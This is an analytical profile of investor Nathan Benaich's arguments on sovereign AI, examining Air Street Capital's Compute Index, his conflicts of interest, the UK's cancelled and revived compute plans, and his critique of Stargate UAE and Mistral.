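# Nathan Benaich on sovereign AI and national computing power

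## Who Nathan Benaich is and how his reports count national computing power

Nathan Benaich is a venture capitalist who founded and runs Air Street Capital, which invests in young AI companies in Europe and the United States. He writes about AI for investors, researchers and policymakers, and edits the State of AI Report, a free annual survey of the field. Between 2024 and 2026, he and his firm published a series of arguments about what a government can do to secure AI of its own. These arguments cover how much computing power a country the size of the UK needs, whether it should pay for domestic models, and what happens to it when another government withdraws access to the best models.

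In *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) traces his interest in AI to a PhD in cancer research and computational biology in the early 2010s, and he has invested in AI companies since 2013. The first State of AI Report appeared in 2018, and Benaich wrote the editions up to 2022 with Ian Hogarth. The *State of AI Report* reference notes list Benaich as sole author since 2023, with the Air Street team producing it. Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report* page dates the latest edition, the ninth, to 8 October 2026. Recent editions are slide decks of 150 to 300 pages on research, industry, politics and safety, and each closes with about ten predictions for the coming year.

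Most of his other writing appears on Air Street Press, where the firm collects its essays, newsletters and news of the companies it has invested in. Some pieces are clearly his own. Benaich (2025) is the sole author of a June 2025 commentary in *Fortune*, and *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty*, from June 2026, is a first-person essay that grew out of remarks he gave to a gathering of AI lab leaders. Other posts, including the updates to the firm's count of the world's AI chips, use "we" and are written on the firm's behalf. Benaich asks readers to cite the 2026 edition of the annual report as the joint work of himself and Air Street Capital. He runs the firm, so it is fair to hold him responsible for what it publishes, but a "we" post is weaker evidence of his personal view than an essay he signed.

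### Terms

"Compute" means the computing power needed to train and run AI models. People measure it in chips, megawatts of electricity or operations per second. Most of it comes from GPUs, a type of chip that the American company NVIDIA dominates. A frontier model is one of the most generally capable models at a given time. Benaich describes the frontier of late 2026 as a race between three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

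An exascale computer can perform at least a billion billion (10^18) calculations a second. The UK government planned to build one in Edinburgh but shelved the plan in 2024. The term comes from scientific supercomputing, where the standard ranking is based on arithmetic with 64-bit numbers. AI models mostly work with much less precise numbers, which the same chips process many times faster, so an exascale rating is not a direct measure of a computer's capacity to train AI.

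Sovereign AI means a government-backed effort to gain national control over some part of AI, such as data centres, chips, models or data. Governments focus mostly on buildings and chips. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, classes 59% of the projects it tracks as infrastructure, 32% as models and 9% as data.

### Financial interests

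Benaich invests in the industry he assesses. In April 2026 Air Street Press' *State of AI* (2026) newsletter announced a new $232 million fund for software, developer tools and infrastructure, biology and defence. Air Street Press' *Air Street Capital*, the firm's review of 2025, lists investments in two European defence companies, Delian Alliance Industries, which makes autonomous weapons and sensing systems, and Polar Mist, which makes unmanned vessels. The firm also holds stakes in two model developers, poolside and Black Forest Labs. Benaich's own portfolio includes Crusoe, which builds AI data centres, and Lambda, which rents out GPUs. He backed both as an individual investor before Air Street, and both appear in the chip counts that Air Street publishes.

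His link to NVIDIA is more recent. On 18 September 2025 NVIDIA (2025) announced a £2 billion investment in British AI startups and named five venture firms as its partners: Accel, Air Street Capital, Balderton Capital, Hoxton Ventures and Phoenix Court. In *It is time to swing big*, published by Air Street Press, Benaich described the offer to startups as a mix of capital, compute and technical expertise, and called NVIDIA "the defining company of the AI era". The published terms add little detail. NVIDIA said the investment would be domiciled in the United States and "activated" in the UK. Neither company disclosed how much would go through Air Street, or whether the firm would invest NVIDIA's money or its own.

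Several of Benaich's policy positions would help these holdings. Public spending on compute creates sales for NVIDIA and gives startups cheaper access to chips. In his June 2026 essay he asks government to be AI's "most demanding early customer", which would suit a firm that owns parts of defence companies and model developers. He also urges European companies to hold their own models where it matters most, and poolside and Black Forest Labs sell such models. He complains that universities take too much from the companies their researchers found, and a venture investor gains directly when universities take less. However, his criticism of sovereign AI programmes in 2025 goes against the interests of NVIDIA, which supplies most of their chips. These interests don't make him wrong, but they are a good reason to check his figures against sources outside Air Street.

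Readers get only partial information about Benaich's financial interests. State of AI Report's *About the State of AI* page presents the report as independent and distinct from "vendor-sponsored reports". This describes how the report is funded but doesn't disclose what Benaich, its editor, owns. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a summary of the 2025 edition on the education company DeepLearning.AI's site, says that Benaich acknowledges unspecified conflicts of interest. He discloses more in the 2026 launch essay, where he names several of his own companies while discussing robotics and biology.

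### How the Compute Index works

Air Street's main contribution to the debate over national computing power is a dataset called the Compute Index. According to Air Street Press' *91% of AI papers used NVIDIA in 2024*, the firm and the data company Zeta Alpha launched it with the 2022 report. The index combines a survey of research papers with a count of machines.

For the survey, Zeta Alpha counts the AI papers that cite a particular chip, which Air Street treats as an early sign of what the wider industry will use. The mid-2026 edition, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), projected 49,339 chip citations for the year, of which NVIDIA's chips accounted for 44,715, or about 91%. The method covers only published work, but the leading labs keep much of their best work private, and researchers who use a model through a cloud service often do not name the chip it runs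 on. Citations of Google's own AI chips fell 7%, although those chips are clearly important at the frontier, while Apple's consumer chips were cited more than twice as often as those of AMD, NVIDIA's nearest conventional rival. The survey is a good guide to which hardware academics use, but readers can learn little from it about how much compute a country has.

Air Street's census lists each large cluster of NVIDIA GPUs under its owner or operator and classes the chips as deployed (running), installing, or announced. Companies that rent a cluster don't get a separate entry, which prevents double counting. NVIDIA sells its newest chips, the Grace-Blackwell generation, in cabinets called NVL72 racks, and Air Street counts each rack as 72 GPUs. A rack holds 36 modules with two GPUs each, so counting modules instead would halve the total.

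Public supercomputing centres publish exact counts, but for private companies State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) uses the best available estimates, drawn from company filings, trade press and analysts.

The total depends heavily on which stages are counted. In the mid-2026 edition, Air Street counted 100,128 Grace-Blackwell GPUs as deployed, 308,640 as being installed and 1.66 million as announced. Of the total of about 2.07 million, 4.8% were deployed and 80% had only been announced. Many of the largest announcements came from national or nationally backed projects, such as HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia, with up to 600,000 GPUs.

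That 4.8% is now out of date, and it was probably too low when Air Street published it. The largest correction concerns Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI. Air Street's July count listed about 110,000 GPUs there, all still being installed, but SpaceX's prospectus of 12 June had already reported 220,000 online. Using that filing would have put the running share near 15%. The October data in State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* (2026) list 550,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 as deployed, based on a post by Musk, and another 440,000 as announced. The deployed figure for that one site is more than five times July's worldwide deployed total. The October page has no new totals, but putting the revised Colossus 2 entry into the July figures gives a running share of between a fifth and a quarter.

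Corrections have also lowered the count. In July Air Street reported that the French company Mistral had switched on a cluster of 13,800 GPUs, and cited it as one reason the deployed total had passed 100,000. By October the compilers had moved the cluster back to "installing" because they found no confirmation that it was operating. Without it, the July total would have been about 86,000.

### National machines against private ones

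JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, is the largest public European machine in the index, with 23,536 GPUs. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448. Colossus 1, xAI's older site in Memphis, has 200,000, about eight and a half times as many as JUPITER. The comparison is reasonably fair because the chips are similar and of the same broad generation. JUPITER's count is exact, so any error is mostly in the figure for Colossus 1.

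Other comparisons are less safe because GPUs differ in computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company documents, converts chips into "H100-equivalents". Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of a single NVIDIA H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts that site at 276,000 H100-equivalents from roughly 230,000 GPUs, including 30,000 newer chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives 1.1 million H100-equivalents from about 440,000 GPUs. The second site therefore has less than twice as many chips as the first but about four times the computing power.

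The census also leaves out every chip that NVIDIA did not make. In March 2026 Epoch AI ranked Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest AI data centre in the world, at about 690,000 H100-equivalents. Air Street's GPU charts omit it because it runs on Amazon's own chips. They also omit the NVIDIA fleets that Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent out by the hour, whose totals the companies do not disclose and Air Street declines to estimate. Epoch AI estimated that its own earlier dataset of more than 500 clusters covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity as of March 2025. Since public machines are easier to find, presumably most of the missing capacity is private and the true gap between national and private compute is wider than the index shows.

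The index leaves out who controls the chips, which is its most awkward omission for an argument about sovereignty. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Anthropic has leased all of it since May 2026. The British company Nscale owns a cluster of 12,600 GPUs at Sines, in Portugal, but Microsoft takes its output. The index lists 260,000 announced GPUs for South Korea, of which the government's own share is at most 50,000; companies such as Samsung and Hyundai account for the rest. A country can therefore rank high on chips and have little say over what runs on them. Air Street itself warned in July that a GPU count was becoming "an incomplete question", though mainly for practical reasons such as power, cooling, permits and debt.

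### Half a million GPUs at Colossus

In his June 2026 essay on Europe, Benaich wrote that a single American site, "xAI's Colossus in Memphis", ran more than half a million GPUs, and that Europe had nothing close to it. He gave no source for the number, and it does not match the index his firm published about two weeks later.

| Source | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Street Press, 1 July 2026 | 200,000 | about 110,000, installing |
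| SpaceX prospectus, 12 June 2026 | no figure cited | 220,000 running |
| Epoch AI and Epoch AI, mid-June 2026 | about 230,000 | about 440,000 |
| State of AI Report, 1 October 2026 | 230,000 | 550,000 running |

No single site had more than half a million chips in any of the June or July figures. Epoch estimates that the two sites together had about 670,000, but this assumes that SpaceXAI had finished a planned expansion of at least 220,000 chips by 15 June, which Epoch infers from the cooling and power equipment at the site. SpaceX had reported only about 450,000 chips online across the two sites. Benaich most likely added the two sites together under one name, or treated a planned figure as the number already running. If Musk's post is right, Colossus 2 alone had passed half a million by late September.

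The error barely weakens his point, because even the lowest figure in the table for a running Colossus site is more than eight times the figure for JUPITER, Europe's largest public machine. But it does show that he can be careless with a number in an essay, even one his own firm tracks.

### The forecasting record

Benaich's predictions offer another check on his judgement, and he deserves credit for tracking how they turn out. In an audit of its forecasts, the State of AI Report (2026) team counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 graded predictions from the 2018 to 2025 editions. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit earns half a point. Many of the predictions concerned unlikely events, so the success rate should not be compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. The latest batch did worse than most, with two hits out of ten.

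In the audit of forecasts made up to 2024, geopolitics ties with investment for the lowest score, at 38% when partial hits get half credit, against 75% for predictions about the AI industry. The geopolitics score is based on only four forecasts, with one hit, one partial hit and two misses. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) page adds three geopolitical forecasts from 2025, one of each grade, which raises the score to 43% across seven forecasts. The 2025 miss concerned sovereign AI. Benaich had predicted that "AI neutrality" would emerge as a foreign policy doctrine as some countries failed to build their own AI, but a year later his team found no new doctrine of this kind.

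Benaich and his team grade their own predictions, and some of the grades are generous. In 2024 they predicted that a sovereign state would invest more than $10 billion in a large American AI lab and trigger a national security review. A year later they concluded that the state-backed deals had been infrastructure partnerships, not investments in labs, but still scored the prediction as a partial hit. The audit also includes a promise that nobody edits a prediction after publication. But according to a note on the scorecard, the 2024 edition broadened an earlier forecast about a large AI company acquiring a chip maker to "acquires or builds", and the team then graded it a hit. Under stricter grading, the geopolitical score to 2024 would fall to one in four. In any case, seven predictions with one-year deadlines are weak evidence about a longer-term argument over what mid-sized countries can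 build.

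## The UK's cancelled £1.3bn computing plans and Air Street's response

In August 2024 Britain's new Labour government shelved two public computing projects worth £1.3 billion, and Air Street asked ministers to reverse the larger of the two cuts. Both projects grew out of the Future of Compute review, an independent study for the previous Conservative government published in March 2023. In November 2022 the UK had only 1.3% of global computing capacity and none of the world's 25 fastest machines, the technology news site DIGIT reported. The reviewers called for a national body to coordinate public computing, immediate investment in building up to an exascale machine in phases, and an immediate increase in capacity for AI research, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge AI expert delivers Future of Compute Review to the UK government*.

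That month's Budget promised £900 million for an exascale computer and an AI Research Resource (AIRR), a publicly funded pool of computing power. The purpose of the money was unclear. Peter Coveney, in *The UK's lack of long-term vision on supercomputing does not compute*, could not tell whether ministers planned a separate AI programme or meant that an exascale machine built from GPUs would suit AI better than the UK's existing computers. The AI news site The Decoder reported the goal as "BritGPT", meaning large models tailored to British culture and needs.

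In October 2023 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced that the exascale machine would go to Edinburgh, according to UKTN's *Labour shelves £1.3bn Tory-pledged AI compute projects* (2024). It would cost £800 million, and the government promised another £500 million for the AIRR.

### Air Street's complaints before the cut

Air Street thought these plans were too small. In the summer of 2023, Air Street Press published an essay on the "AI Fairy", the belief that AI would repair public services at little cost. The review had proposed a national cluster of 3,000 GPUs. Air Street objected that a cluster of that size was several years away and would still leave the UK short of the level most corporate labs had already reached.

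Benaich made the same argument to the House of Lords that September. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records him telling peers that the UK could not lead in technology through "piecemeal amounts of money" and had to "try to swing big". In notes Air Street Press published afterwards, he said that British researchers had fewer than 1,000 GPUs between them, and that some corporate labs already had ten times the review's target. He also cited Anthropic's suggestion that the United States spend $4 billion over three years on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

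However, the notes show that he expected little from such spending at the frontier. He wrote that the government's levers would "make a difference around the margins" unless computing costs fell suddenly or researchers found a less demanding method. He thought it "essentially inevitable" that only a few companies would build the most powerful models, much as two companies design the operating systems on most of the world's computers. He wanted to "swing big" on computing power and data for researchers and smaller firms, including a national data bank for British companies that build language models, but he did not propose that the state build a language model itself.

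Later that year Air Street rejected the idea outright. Air Street Press compared a "sovereign LLM" (a national large language model) to Quaero, a Franco-German search engine that was supposed to challenge Google. Quaero received about €400 million from governments and industry, which was a lot of money but far too little for the task. The French and German teams began to clash within a year and later parted ways. To avoid a repeat, Air Street proposed five tests for public investment in technology:

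- whether government has a clear reason to act
- whether a friendly country already offers the capability
- how likely that country is to cut off access, and whether the investment would help if it did
- whether the result would still depend on the same foreign suppliers
- whether the government can spend enough to make it work

Air Street argued that there was a compelling case for providing computing power to researchers and young companies, because GPUs were scarce and expensive. That argument was based on shortage rather than independence. A British cluster full of NVIDIA chips would do poorly on the fourth test.

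Some experts shared the doubts about a national model. When members of the House of Lords called for a British model for the public sector, Lionel Tarassenko, a machine-learning researcher and new member of the Lords, dismissed the plan, as reported in The Stack's *House of Lords homegrown "sovereign" British LLM plan slammed as "pointless"*.

By March 2024 Air Street had turned against the Edinburgh machine too. In Air Street Press' *Real talk*, written the day after the spring Budget, the firm complained that ministers kept citing a £1.5 billion investment in computing but had never published an itemised list. As far as Air Street could tell, most of the money would go to one facility in Edinburgh that entrepreneurs would not be able to use.

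### Whether the money existed

The BBC broke the news of the cancellation in early August 2024. *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reports that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told BBC News the Conservatives had promised the money but never allocated it in the department's budget. Andrew Griffith, speaking for the Conservatives, replied that officials had told ministers before the election the department would probably underspend that year.

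Both accounts can be true. An underspend in one financial year does not pay for an £800 million machine that takes several years to build, and Griffith did not say that the Treasury had approved the full cost. John Womersley, a special adviser at the University of Edinburgh, gave the department's version some support when he told Times Higher Education that people there "knew this wasn't nailed down" but thought it would probably go ahead. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for the computer.

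The government did not cut a separate £300 million that it had already distributed for the AIRR, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*.

In its September 2024 newsletter, Air Street Press said the government was in "panic mode" and was defending itself by claiming that the earlier commitments were unfunded and that the exascale machine would have been unsuitable for AI. It called both claims "highly misleading" but gave no evidence in the newsletter, referring readers to an explanation elsewhere. Its objection to the funding claim is in tension with Air Street's own complaint six months earlier that nobody had itemised the £1.5 billion.

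Its criticism of the way the government made policy was stronger. Ministers had cancelled the projects only days after they asked Matt Clifford, chair of the government's research agency ARIA, to write an AI Opportunities Action Plan that would cover infrastructure. Supercomputing specialists made a similar complaint. In *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*, Coveney and Highfield (2024) asked for a long-term plan that could survive changes of government. Coveney had already seen the body that managed British supercomputing announce, in 2010, that there would be no national machine after 2012.

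The annual *State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024) was much milder. Its one sentence on the Edinburgh decision, which said that the UK had frozen investment in several projects, was on a slide about how small public computing schemes were compared with private ones.

### What Air Street asked for

Air Street sent Clifford its proposals that August, after Alex Chalmers, its platform lead, attended a roundtable at 10 Downing Street. In Air Street Press' *Rediscovering the UK's AI ambition*, the firm called the decision to scrap the national supercomputing facility "short-sighted and wrong" and asked the government to reverse it. The submission did not mention the £500 million for the AIRR.

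Most of what Air Street wrote about computing concerned who should be able to use it. It wanted the government to give access to companies as well as academics, but only to companies that had not yet raised a Series B, the funding round that start-ups with a working product usually use to expand. This limit was meant to stop the scheme from becoming a subsidy for established firms.

Air Street thought applications had to be quick because it saw a gap in the market for short bursts of computing. A team might need a few days on a large machine to check whether its models improve predictably with scale before committing to a much longer training run. An application process that takes months is useless for such a short test. A year earlier, Air Street had cited a San Francisco computing group's single-form application as an example to follow, and accepted that some capacity would go to projects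 that failed.

Air Street suggested judging applicants by outside evidence, such as a team's publications and submissions to major conferences, instead of a government assessment. This would save time, but it would favour people with academic records over founders whose best work is private or commercial.

The firm also suggested that a private company might run the cluster better than the government, and named CoreWeave and Crusoe as candidates. The submission did not mention Benaich's personal investment in Crusoe. The idea may still be good, since both companies are in the business of running large GPU clusters, but Clifford's team should have been told about the investment.

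The submission's other main theme was that government should be "a customer, not an investor". Air Street argued that officials are poor at choosing companies, and that a technically ambitious start-up that needs a government shareholder by its Series B has probably failed to find a market. In its view, public money only keeps talented people and capital tied up in such a company. Air Street therefore wanted the state to stop investing directly in start-ups after Series A, and to invest earlier only in companies with a clear link to national security.

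A contract gives a start-up revenue and shows other buyers that its product works. To make contracts easier to win, Air Street proposed that departments test early products against each other in rounds, pay the start-ups that get past the first round, and give the winner a multi-year contract instead of a pilot. It noted that government spending is about 45% of UK GDP. That figure includes pensions, benefits and salaries, so the market open to technology companies is far smaller.

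Air Street made an exception for its own industry, venture capital. It proposed a public fund to invest in British companies whose Series A or B round was led by a top American venture firm. A smaller venture fund that already held shares, but could not afford its full allotment in the new round, would pass its right to buy new shares to the government and take a share of the profits. Officials would do no checks of their own and would not speak to the company. So Air Street accepted public money buying shares in companies, but objected to civil servants choosing which ones.

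### Whether either project would have reached the frontier

Scientific supercomputers and AI training clusters may contain the same chips, but climate and physics simulations often need more precise arithmetic than AI training does. EPCC, Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, argued after the cancellation that AI rarely replaces simulation and that the UK still needed a machine for the largest scientific calculations. But some experts found the Edinburgh scheme too focused on traditional simulation, according to a report in *The Economist* quoted in a forum post, *UK exascale in trouble*.

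Even so, "unsuitable for AI" went too far, as a rough calculation shows. American rules introduced in 2023 required labs to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that Benaich and Chalmers describe as slightly above GPT-4. An exascale computer performing 10^18 operations a second would take 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to reach that threshold. If the same chips ran ten times faster at the lower precision that AI uses, the time would fall to about four months. Large training runs usually achieve less than half of a machine's peak speed, so the run would more likely take eight months or more. Edinburgh could therefore have trained something close to GPT-4, but only by suspending its scientific work and shutting out all other users during the run, and well after OpenAI had done it.

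The £500 million for the AIRR would have bought a more useful AI cluster, but not a frontier one. Anthropic's proposal of $4 billion for 100,000 GPUs is $40,000 each. At that price and the exchange rate of the time, £500 million would have paid for about 16,000 GPUs. Meta had just used that many to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model, but xAI already had a cluster of 100,000. The whole £1.3 billion would have bought only about 42,000.

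Neither project, then, would have put the UK near the frontier, and Benaich had made the same general point to the Lords a year before the cut. Researchers and start-ups lost a large amount of ordinary capacity. For Air Street's purposes, the AIRR money was probably the greater loss. Womersley, though he was defending the Edinburgh project, pointed out that ten times as many problems need a tenth of an exascale machine's power, and a hundred times as many need a hundredth. He warned against putting too much of the budget into one peak machine. Start-ups that need short bursts of computing are at the smaller end of that range, yet Air Street's submission asked for the Edinburgh machine to be reinstated.

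### What the government did next

Clifford's Action Plan came out on 13 January 2025. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, ministers accepted, at least in part, all of its recommendations, including a new supercomputing facility and at least a twentyfold increase in the country's sovereign computing capacity by 2030. The Compute Roadmap followed in July 2025. According to the trade body techUK, the government would spend up to £2 billion, with more than £1 billion for the AIRR and up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer service in Edinburgh.

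Within a year, the government had promised most of the funding Air Street wanted. Edinburgh's new allocation was only £50 million less than the original, and the AIRR was to receive at least twice the £500 million it had lost. Air Street deserves little of the credit, since the university, techUK and many scientists had lobbied for the same thing.

The twentyfold target is small compared with the growth in frontier training. In *24 Months*, written when she was technology secretary, Liz Kendall says the computing power used to train frontier models has grown four to five times a year for over a decade. Over five years, that is an increase of about 1,000 to 3,000 times. If the trend continued to 2030, a twentyfold larger AIRR would be 50 to 150 times smaller relative to a frontier training run than it was at the start. By Benaich's figures, four American hyperscalers plan to invest roughly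 $733 billion in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the Roadmap's £2 billion in less than a day and a half. The Tony Blair Institute concludes that the UK lacks the money, land and energy to keep pace and should concentrate on using AI widely, while still building more data centres.

The revival contributed little to the machines in use in 2026. In June, RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) listed two AIRR sites: Isambard-AI in Bristol, and Cambridge's Dawn with its upgrade, Zenith. Isambard-AI, which opened fully in July 2025, and the original Dawn both date from the Conservatives' first round of AIRR funding, which Labour kept.

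The AI Hardware Plan of June 2026 includes £750 million for a further AI supercomputer, which will combine several kinds of chip. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* gives 2030 as its start date and says it will join the AIRR. This looks like a separate commitment from the Edinburgh service of 2025, although the price is the same. RCR Wireless also places the new machine in Edinburgh, but it may have confused the two.

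Air Street's advice on access had mixed results. Companies can now use the AIRR alongside researchers, which meets its main demand. But when the government launched the Roadmap, it promised priority to projects that served its own goals, particularly economic growth and the health service, rather than leaving selection to outside measures of quality, according to the UK government's *Engines of AI primed to accelerate new breakthroughs*. Large companies benefit too. The Stack's *UK gets $1.5bn AI Hardware Plan* reports that a coalition backed by the bank HSBC and the defence company BAE plans to train a "sovereign model" on Isambard-AI. Air Street had opposed both a British model of this kind and public computing for established firms. It is unclear whether a small start-up can now get a few days of computing time quickly. Public computing is still based at universities, and there is no sign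 that a company like CoreWeave or Crusoe will take over its daily running.

Ministers have been more cautious than the coalition about a national model. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the UK should build its own, as Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland had. The minister replied that the priority was access to the best models, wherever they came from, though the government was open to backing British developers. That is close to Benaich's position in 2023.

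Investment is the area where the government has moved furthest from Air Street's advice. In September 2025 a minister told the Lords that the "next phase" was to secure investment for companies developing the latest models in the UK, according to Parallel Parliament's *Open Artificial Intelligence Service* (2025). UKTN's *The UK's AI future depends on more than compute* (2026) reports that a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund followed in April 2026. It is less clear whether the fund buys shares. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report of January 2026 describes the money as funding "to back UK AI companies", which could mean shares, grants or computing time. If the fund takes direct stakes in companies past Series A, or in younger ones with no link to national security, it does what Air Street warned against. Grants or computing time would not go against that warning,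 but they would still make the government a backer of these companies rather than the customer Air Street wanted it to be.

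## Stargate UAE, Mistral and Benaich's 2025 case against sovereign AI

In June 2025 Benaich turned from British policy to the sovereign AI programmes that governments worldwide were announcing. Benaich (2025) argued in *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding* that countries become more dependent on foreign suppliers the harder they push for independence, which he called the "sovereign AI paradox". The commentary appeared in *Fortune* and, under its full title, *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding. The reality is closer to digital colonialism*, on Air Street Press.

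### How the argument works

Benaich begins by arguing that a government paying for its own frontier model or data centre spends much of the money on American chips and the software that runs on them. It also relies on less visible imports, because workers abroad label much of the training data, and developers filter that data and tune their models with proprietary American tools that are hard to replace later.

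He then argues that the model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) a country does own soon lose their value, because developers release new ones every few months, faster than governments make policy. Chips, data pipelines and skilled labour last longer. If those remain foreign, he concludes, owning a model is "symbolic". The result is a kind of "digital colonialism", in which countries can get the technology but are tied to foreign suppliers at every layer.

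The first step is well supported, but the second is weaker, because chips also age quickly and a model still works after rivals overtake it. The conclusion goes further than the evidence. A government that rents an American model through an American cloud already depends on foreign chips, a foreign data centre and a foreign developer. If it builds its own data centre with NVIDIA chips, it is still dependent, but not obviously more so. To show that the programme made things worse, Benaich would have to identify something the country gave up, and the commentary offers little evidence of this.

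The commentary builds on an Air Street Press post from the month before, *From AI datacenter to AI factory*, which discussed why NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, had started to call data centres "AI factories". The post called the new name a political rebrand, since "factory" suggests jobs and national industry, which helps politicians justify subsidies. But the buildings employ few people, and their parts come from all over the world, including chips from TSMC in Taiwan, memory from South Korea, and servers that Foxconn assembles. In *Fortune*, Benaich applied the point to other countries. He wrote that calling a data centre an AI factory does not make it sovereign, just as repackaging Microsoft's Bing did not make Qwant a European search engine.

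Air Street's post was mainly about the United States, so "colonialism" is an awkward word. America also depends on foreign factories, but unlike most countries, it can block exports of the finished chips. The post was also less critical of the "sovereign AI" label than the commentary was. In it, Air Street advised companies that build AI infrastructure to go along with the political story, advice that would suit Benaich's investment in Crusoe.

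### Who controls Stargate UAE and Mistral

Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt cluster on a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the partners' joint announcement (SoftBank Group, *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE*, 2025), the Emirati company G42 will build it, OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, and NVIDIA will supply the chips and Cisco the networking and security. Mistral is a French developer that owns its models. Benaich says less about its suppliers, noting only that a European lab may keep its weights in a French data centre but still runs them on American hardware and software. Air Street's chip index lists a cluster of NVIDIA GPUs under Mistral's name.

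| Layer | Stargate UAE | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | NVIDIA supplies them. Washington can block new deliveries. | NVIDIA supplies them. Washington can block new deliveries. |
| Site | OpenAI and Oracle operate it and could withdraw. The UAE could close it. | Benaich places it in France but names no operator. France could close it. |
| Model | OpenAI owns it and could end the service. | Mistral owns it. Nobody can recall weights that users have downloaded. |

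American control over the Abu Dhabi campus goes beyond the supply of chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus's computing power as reserved for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, with checks on customers' identities. In July 2025 American officials discussed cutting off G42's direct access to the chips, of which it was due to receive about 20%, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in a reader comment on IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025).

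The talk of sovereignty came largely from the suppliers. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents the project as part of a plan to help governments build "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government", and Oracle's Larry Ellison said it set a new standard for digital sovereignty. Benaich was right to object, but these claims also make Stargate UAE easy to criticize. Another Abu Dhabi project has a better claim to be called sovereign. CNAS lists a $3.54 billion "sovereign AI cloud" with more than 4,000 NVIDIA GPUs, which Oracle runs for the emirate's government to keep sensitive data inside its borders.

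The terms of the deal, which Benaich did not use, are the best evidence for the paradox. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for NVIDIA chips and other technology. It gave up its main alternative supplier, so in that sense its dependence did deepen. But the break with China is not complete. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that an Emirati model project uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, as a base.

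Benaich also overlooked the risk of physical attack. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters reports that Emirati officials now expect to spread the rest of the campus across the country and may build parts of it underground. Building at home gives a government more legal control over its computers but also puts them within range of its enemies. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts only as "expected" to start operating in 2026.

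### The $20 billion figure

Benaich wrote that the UAE was spending $20 billion on Stargate UAE, but gave no source. Quartz noted that no official price was given at the launch. He may have taken the number from Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025), in which a source said that new Emirati investments could total $20 billion, with $8–10 billion going to the Gulf and the same amount to the United States. If so, his figure is roughly double what the UAE would spend at home.

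The other possible origin is a construction estimate. OpenAI had told the Biden administration that a one-gigawatt data centre would cost $20 billion, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it will build massive data centers in the UAE* (2025). That covers the whole site, whose cost several partners might share. By September 2026 Reuters put the cost at $30 billion.

So the scale was about right for the project but not for the Emirati contribution. The Axios version would have helped Benaich's argument, since about half of the UAE's money would pay for computing power in the United States.

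In 2024, the State of AI Report team forecast that a sovereign state would invest $10 billion in an American lab and face a national security review. The team later gave the forecast a generous "Partial", based on infrastructure deals that included Stargate UAE. Washington had to approve that project, but it did so under its export controls rather than through a national security review.

The kind of deal Air Street had forecast became more likely in November 2026. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that Gulf funds were discussing whether to join an OpenAI financing round of $20–30 billion. The talks came a year too late for the forecast, and the sum covers the whole round, so one state's share could be well under $10 billion.

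### Whether DeepSeek overtook Mistral

To show how quickly national models lose their value, Benaich wrote that more efficient Chinese models such as DeepSeek had surpassed Mistral. He cited no benchmark, but the claim is probably right. State of AI Report's scorecard shows DeepSeek-R1 ahead of OpenAI's o1 on two mathematics tests and one software engineering test, and CNAS credits American and Chinese companies with virtually all of the top-ranked models, though neither source compares DeepSeek with Mistral directly. The word "efficient" is more doubtful, because Benaich himself wrote in Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) that the alarm over DeepSeek's "$5M training run" had been overblown.

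France does not lose control of anything if Mistral falls behind. French users can keep running Mistral's models, and they can also run DeepSeek's in France because its weights are free to download. The risk of falling behind is a good argument against spending billions on a national model that someone else will soon beat with a free one, but it does little to show that owning a model makes a country more dependent.

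Benaich's argument is stronger on infrastructure. He pointed out that France and the UAE were jointly funding what its backers call Europe's largest AI campus, again with American technology. Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* notes a similar irony at a French-sponsored event about building a European AI stack, whose partners included G42 and NVIDIA.

### What Benaich would fund instead

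Benaich wanted governments to invest in the parts of AI that connect data to working products. He named four:

- experts who can produce and check training data
- security
- open-source engineering tools
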